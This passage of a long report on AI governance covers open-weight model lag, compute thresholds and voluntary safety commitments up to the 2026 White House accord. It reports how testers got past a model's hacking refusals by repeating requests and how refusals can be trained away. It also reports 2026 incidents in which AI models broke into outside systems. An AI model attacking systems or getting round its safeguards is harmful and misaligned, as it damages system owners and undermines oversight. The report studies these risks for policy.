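| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Copies appeared on several websites | About 1 week | Users broke the terms of access |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca, from Stanford University | About 3 months | Researchers imitated it for less than $600 |
| GPT-3 | Gopher, from DeepMind | About 7 months | A rival company built its own model |
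| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | OpenFold | About 2 years | Researchers reproduced and published it |

The examples show different things. Nvidia's release and the LLaMA leak made the models themselves available to anyone. DeepMind is a large company that regulators can easily find, and its work on Gopher did not give criminals a copy of GPT-3. The Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training LLaMA on answers from another OpenAI model, and later research suggested that models trained this way do not fully match the larger model's abilities. The paper acknowledges that the examples are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial. It estimates that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years.

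A more useful measure for public safety is the time before an equally capable open-weight model appears, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had achieved the same score as an open-weight model on a general index. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's estimate for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests, eight of which keep their data private.

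| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 2026 | Various | 4–6 months |
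| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 2026 | Various | 8–10 months |

Part of the variation comes from timing. The best open model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from a Chinese company, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The choice of tests matters too. Open models may do relatively well on public tests because their developers can train on similar questions.

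For hacking, UK AISI had earlier found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, so its figure of four to seven months suggests that the gap narrowed. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months does not show that the gap widened again, because Epoch AI used a different measure. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

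The evidence for rapid spread is, on the whole, stronger now than in 2023, when the paper's usual estimate was one to two years. These figures may somewhat overstate the speed, since laboratories can have better models they have not released.

### The benefits and dangers of open weights

With an open-weight model, the hospital in the earlier example could process patients' records on its own computers without sending them to an AI company. It could adapt the model to its work, and no provider could later alter or withdraw it. AISI lists these advantages and uses open-weight models in some of its safety research.

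Open models can also be much cheaper, which would benefit criminals too. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack.

Once people have copies of a model, its developer can no longer monitor every copy, ban users or withdraw the model. The model's refusals offer little protection, since people with the weights can often train them away. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers overcame this without retraining it, by asking a few more times. Anderljung and his co-authors said open release could be "an important public good", but thought developers of the most dangerous models should wait until they could show that release was safe. They compared this to security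 researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

The harm from open models has so far been less than some people feared. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, several commentators warned of severe consequences if criminals obtained a model with its hacking skills. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, had reached that level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He had suggested that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had been released as an open model in April.

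A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive period of repairs and doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. A month or two is a short time to judge the danger. The disclosures also don't show that open models caused more harm, because people trying to protect software look for flaws and report them too.

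*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what an open model can do. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Lee found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. One of these attacks could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened a particular web page. Lambert points out that the attacker would still need to get people to open that page, so the model performs only one stage of a successful crime.

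Rapid spread is a reason to act before release, but it also limits what one government can achieve. A British or American law might not reach a Chinese developer, and a criminal can ignore a ban on downloading its model. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses. Rules on developers might lengthen this period, but hospitals and banks still have to use it to improve their defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise. Anderljung and his co-authors accept that a different approach would be best if millions of people could build frontier models. Governments might then have to do more to regulate uses and protect people against attacks.

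### Disagreements about facts and about burdens

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can measure how accurately developers forecast new abilities, how long safeguards last and how quickly open models catch up. They can also study whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, though this is harder because the answer may change with each new model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt (The Next Web reports both views).

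People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about who should bear the burden of safety. For example, a developer might be able to prevent a certain number of attacks on hospitals by delaying a model for six months, while the hospitals could prevent the same number by spending more on security. The delay would burden the developer and everyone with a good use for the model, while patients or taxpayers would pay for the extra security. Testing the model cannot determine which arrangement is fairer. Anderljung and his co-authors favour putting more of the burden on developers of frontier models, partly because smaller companies that build on those models then don't have to deal with the problems the developers have solved.

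Restrictions on open models would burden people who may have no commercial alternative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants offline. Both could continue under a rule that covered only frontier models, but not under a general ban on open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

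## Computing power as a legal threshold

Lawmakers who regulate the developers of frontier models need a way to decide which models the rules cover, preferably before anyone has built a dangerous one. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have usually relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training the most advanced models takes more than 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) of these operations.

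### Why lawmakers chose computation

A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training begins, and has good reason to because a large run is expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of computing time at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms. A regulator can also require precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data.

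Computing power is less directly connected to danger. More computation predictably lowers a language model's error at predicting text, a lower error usually comes with greater ability, and greater ability can make misuse or failure more harmful. None of these relationships is exact, and Heim and Koessler call training computation a "very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it to better proxies, such as tests of dangerous abilities, because those are harder to run and need a finished model.

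Computing power also spreads less easily than software, which people can copy at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power practical to govern: governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

### How to count the operations

A common rule of thumb for language models is

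training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, one multiplication and one addition. It does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would reach the American threshold if it were trained on about 33 trillion tokens.

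One can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the time they run and the share of their full speed they achieve. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. The European Commission (2025) includes both methods in its guidelines on general-purpose models, roughly the EU's term for foundation models.

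Executive Order 14110 also had a threshold for computing clusters, groups of connected machines in one data centre. It applied to a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, about as much as 320,000 A100s. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the order's threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the run would take about 29 days. At that rate, the cluster would pass the EU threshold in less than three days.

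### The thresholds in force since 2023

| Rule | Threshold | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Models in general | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²³ operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Computing clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 |
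| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP | Models that count as general-purpose | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models | Since January 2026 |

The American order mainly required companies to report to the government, while the EU and Californian laws contain wider safety duties. According to the Federal Register, the order's figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of EU enforcement to 2 August 2026.

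The EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Commission's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, applies to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that experts looked at eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission considered 10²³ FLOP typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens.

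### Better algorithms and small models

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points out that neither the White House nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold. New abilities are hard to predict, which leaves little basis for choosing one.

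Much of her evidence concerns small models. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Developers had learned to select better data, train on the answers of larger models and improve a model after pre-training.

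These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem for thresholds, which count operations rather than parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as training one with 120 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. But Hooker is right that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. A fixed threshold will then miss models as capable as those it once covered.

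Thresholds are harder to set for specialised models. Hooker notes that a biological model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the order's 10²³ threshold about six times over without seeming much more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data, so that the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, applied instead. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a threshold made sense for specialised biological tools. These tools need about 100 times less computation than general-purpose models, so many more people can build them, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data.

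Two models trained with the same amount of computation also fall on the same side of a legal threshold, even if only one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. This objection is weaker than it looks, because such training is often easy to undo and a regulator may want to examine both models anyway.

### Computation after training

Using a trained model, which researchers call inference, takes further computation. By another rule of thumb, generating one token takes about two operations per parameter. The model with 500 billion parameters would therefore use about 10¹⁷ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, roughly two billionths of its training total. A developer can let a model reason for much longer, or generate many answers and choose the best, without adding to the total that counts toward the legal threshold.

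Hooker cites estimates that a group of improvements made outside the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the upper end of that range is above the American threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme illustration, in which a developer uses 10²⁴ training FLOP and extra inference to reach performance that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training FLOP.

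*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that the benefits of extra inference compute level off unless researchers find new ways to use it. Most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model like GPT-4. The paper still considers inference a big challenge for compute thresholds. A law cannot easily add inference compute to the total, because the amount depends on how each customer uses the model, and the same model could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another.

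Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to advance a model's capabilities by several generations. They recommended counting only the computation used in pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They suggested that regulators could instead allow a roughly tenfold safety margin, which would cover an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation but not a 20-fold one.

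Their recommendation now looks weaker than the rest of their argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that inference and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, have become more important relative to pre-training. EU and Californian lawmakers chose to count computation used in later training as well, which now seems the better choice, although it still leaves out inference.

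Ansari examined 20 ways of governing inference directly, by monitoring how people use models, verifying what a provider is running or enforcing limits. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, and measures that depend on a cloud provider are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

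### Is a crude first filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler reply to the critics that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" that identifies models deserving a closer look and triggers fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Other fields already use thresholds this way. Under EU law, for example, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users must assess its risks, although the number of users does not prove that it is harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that a compute threshold should not decide whether a developer may go ahead with something risky.

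This answers the complaint that some large models are harmless well enough, since their developers only have to pay for a few tests. It doesn't address the complaint that some small models are dangerous, because the filter excludes those before anyone has tested them. The Commission can designate models below its threshold, which helps, but officials first need a reason to look at them. Ansari is more critical of thresholds than Heim and Koessler are, but still considers them useful for identifying potentially dangerous models.

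Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are difficult to evade, because a developer that uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. Ansari, however, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on getting around a threshold by changing methods, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model or building on parts of an existing one. Hooker adds that a law may leave unclear how to count a system made of several models. The Commission has since published guidelines that give developers in Europe more detail.

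### How many models exceed the thresholds

In July 2024, only one model on the European market had officially reported training compute above 10²⁵ operations, according to Heim and Koessler, though a few others had probably passed that level. None had a reported total above 10²⁶. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵. It estimated that two of them exceeded 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

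These figures are uncertain because developers often keep the details secret. Epoch AI estimated some totals from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, at an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵, could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed it.

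The numbers have almost certainly grown since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, both from spring 2025, project how many models will exceed each threshold.

| Threshold | Date | Middle projection | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
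| 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | Not given here | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats versions built on the same training run as one, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to supervise. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that met the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³.

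Falling prices account for part of the growth. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would cost about $3.5 million by mid-2026.

### Should the thresholds rise or fall?

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because they reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Reasons to raise it include falling computing prices, which bring more small firms above it each year, and experience showing that models just above it are safe. There is no formula for weighing these reasons against each other.

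Governments have mostly argued for raising the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold within months.

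Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models. She would also combine computation with other measures in an index of risk. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer from the research lab she headed, also recommends thresholds that change over time. A percentage would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, and the same share of models would escape scrutiny even in a year when most were dangerous.

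### Revenue and tests of ability

California's SB 53 adds a financial test by reserving its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. This keeps small firms exempt from those duties even as computation becomes cheaper. But revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous a developer's models are, and a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it had many customers.

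Other proposals would base thresholds more directly on ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that several thresholds could apply at once, one for general capabilities and others for particular dangers, and that meeting any one of them would be enough to bring a system under scrutiny. A small model that was unusually good at biology could then come under scrutiny without a large training run.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, relies on a test of a model's abilities instead of a compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies were to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, of a model's ability in cyber operations. The results would determine whether the model was a "covered frontier model". The government would ask developers of such models to submit them for voluntary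 review. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides whether a model is covered.

Such a benchmark can identify a small model that is good at hacking and exclude a large one that is not. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions. But developers cannot work out in advance whether a planned model will qualify, as they could with a FLOP count, and outsiders cannot check whether the standard is sensible. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

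## Voluntary commitments by companies

In mid-2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had rules in force that imposed duties on frontier-model developers who crossed a legal threshold, so officials asked companies for voluntary commitments. Because no law enforces these commitments, how far anyone should rely on them depends on how precise they are, whether outsiders can check compliance, and what the company stands to lose by breaking them.

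Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to take safety seriously, but if it promises outside testers two weeks with every new model before release, releasing one after a week plainly breaks the promise. Outside checks and the cost of being caught reinforce each other. Suppose a company could save $20 million by skipping a test, and outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of finding out. On money alone, skipping the test would pay unless discovery cost the company more than $200 million in fines, lost customers and departing staff. If outsiders had an even chance of finding out, a loss of just over $40 million would be enough to deter the company.

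Voluntary commitments have some advantages over law. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, aim at something other than limiting their legal liability, and follow the same practice in several countries. But a commitment is hard to keep when it is expensive and a competitor has stopped keeping its own.

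### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to:

- test their models with red teams from inside and outside the company, for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking
- share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and each other
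- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- study risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
- develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI

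Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but this did not cancel the commitments.

The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it said included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read literally, it covered nothing then on sale. A company some way behind OpenAI could also have kept releasing better models without committing to test them. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

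A few of the promises are fairly easy to check, such as offering a reward for reported flaws. Others are so vague that they hardly commit the companies to anything, such as the promise to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The companies agreed to let outsiders test their models, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did, and a company that broke a promise risked only embarrassment.

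### An industry forum, a G7 code and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in the same month. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum lets competitors share information about dangers, as they had promised the White House, and publishes technical reports on putting safety policies into practice. It can help a willing company keep a promise, but it is not an outside check because the companies are its members.

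The G7 countries published their code of conduct on 30 October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima process. Its 11 actions largely resemble the White House list, and the sixth covers the security of model weights. The G7 addressed the code to developers in general, so at first no particular company had promised to follow it. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. The answers make companies' practices easier to compare, but the companies describe their own practices and face no penalty if they don't reply.

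At the summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

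These commitments were more precise than the earlier ones, and anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, since the company chooses the limit, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. A company with a very high limit could keep the promise without changing anything. The governments meeting in Seoul did not set a common limit or give themselves any power to enforce the limits that companies chose.

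### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues examined all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word, and gave each company a yes or no on whether it had published enough evidence of having done what the indicator describes. They used only documents the companies had released by 31 December 2024, which they found by hand and with an AI search tool.

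Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it seems more moderate, because two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

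Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each had 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Evidence the researchers looked for | Companies that had published it, out of 16 |
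|---|---|
| Reports on what the model can do | 16 |
| Reports on inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team tests for every kind of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| Trust and safety teams with real resources or authority | 2 |
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support for public understanding of AI | 0 |

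All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The study does not compare the companies' behaviour with what they would have done without the commitments, so it cannot show that the commitments changed it. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices suited the commitments better. That seems likely, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence.

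### Disclosure and conduct

This kind of score measures what a company has disclosed, which may differ from what it does. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without disclosing it would have scored badly.

The scores for protecting model weights are probably misleading for this reason. Companies averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. But companies have a strong commercial interest in protecting their weights, and publishing details of their defences could help a thief. Some of the 11 also do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. The average of 34% for rewarding outside reports of flaws is more worrying. Such rewards work only if outsiders know about them, so companies had little reason to keep them secret.

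Scores can also be too generous. The average for identifying AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and so received full marks. The average among the other eight was about 84%. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

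OpenAI's later conduct better illustrates why readers should not treat a high score as a forecast of how a company will behave under pressure. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. This does not prove that OpenAI's top score was wrong, since the researchers had stopped collecting evidence in 2024.

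A year after the first commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-team testing and watermarks but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The replies could cover unpublished work, but they were still the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and suggest that companies publish a report on their actions within about six months.

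### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump returned to voluntary commitments after the break-ins of 2026. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Reports in December list SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

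Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang of Nvidia then helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, though they sent representatives to the lunch where the others agreed on it.

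*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and release frontier models. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all these groups and make sure that the company acts on them.

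| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Subject | Eight promises, from weapons to watermarks | Controls on frontier models |
| Outside check on compliance | None | An auditor that the company hires |
| Dates | Immediate effect, no later deadlines | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Legal penalty | None | None |

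The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before their own standards are due, and they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

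The "key areas" that the companies' promised internal controls must monitor are not yet completely defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the same meeting. A company could therefore meet every deadline with controls that cover very little.

### Arguments about the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks thought the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open.

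There is a good case that the accord improves on the 2023 commitments. It applies during training as well as after release, and several of the 2026 break-ins involved models that companies were still testing. It also makes particular people responsible for finding and fixing problems. If an internal team reports a danger to the board committee, directors will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about it. Companies can also adopt controls without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Congress has not agreed on one, and Johnson considers the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

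Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called the accord a start, and its text says that turning the controls into law may eventually make sense. Critics doubt that companies will change enough without legal pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

The accord depends heavily on auditors. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit them and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but her concern is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants work under professional rules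 and can lose their licences.

Even a strict auditor may lack good methods. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. The four layers also send the auditor's findings to the company's board, not to the public. Wang and colleagues could look for published evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises, but outsiders may know less about compliance with the accord, even if more checking happens inside the companies.

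The consequences of breaking the accord are equally uncertain. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan more accurately calls them voluntary. The task force has some informal influence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

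A company that breaks the accord could still pay heavily if its conduct also breaks a law. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unauthorised access to computers. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Such costs could give companies a reason to maintain good controls, but existing law would impose those costs even without the accord.

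### Later commitments in Paris and Britain

Companies made two more sets of promises before the end of 2026. On 9 November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

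The companies promised shutdown mechanisms for their models and testing by outsiders. A shutdown mechanism is a fairly concrete promise, and independent testers could test it. But the signatories did not agree on shared risk limits, so each can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous, as under the Seoul commitments. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement.

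The Dumfries House Principles, which companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed in early December, are broader still. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the ten principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland two months before the signing. They include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding the principles are. Even if they are binding, their wording would make a breach hard to prove, because a company whose agent had broken into another firm's computers could still claim that it had designed the agent to be safe.

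## The Bletchley summit and government testing of models

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept a promise about dangerous models unless they can test the models themselves. On 26 October 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a government institute to test models, the week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States have since tested many models, but have usually needed the developers' consent.

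### Sunak's case for government testers

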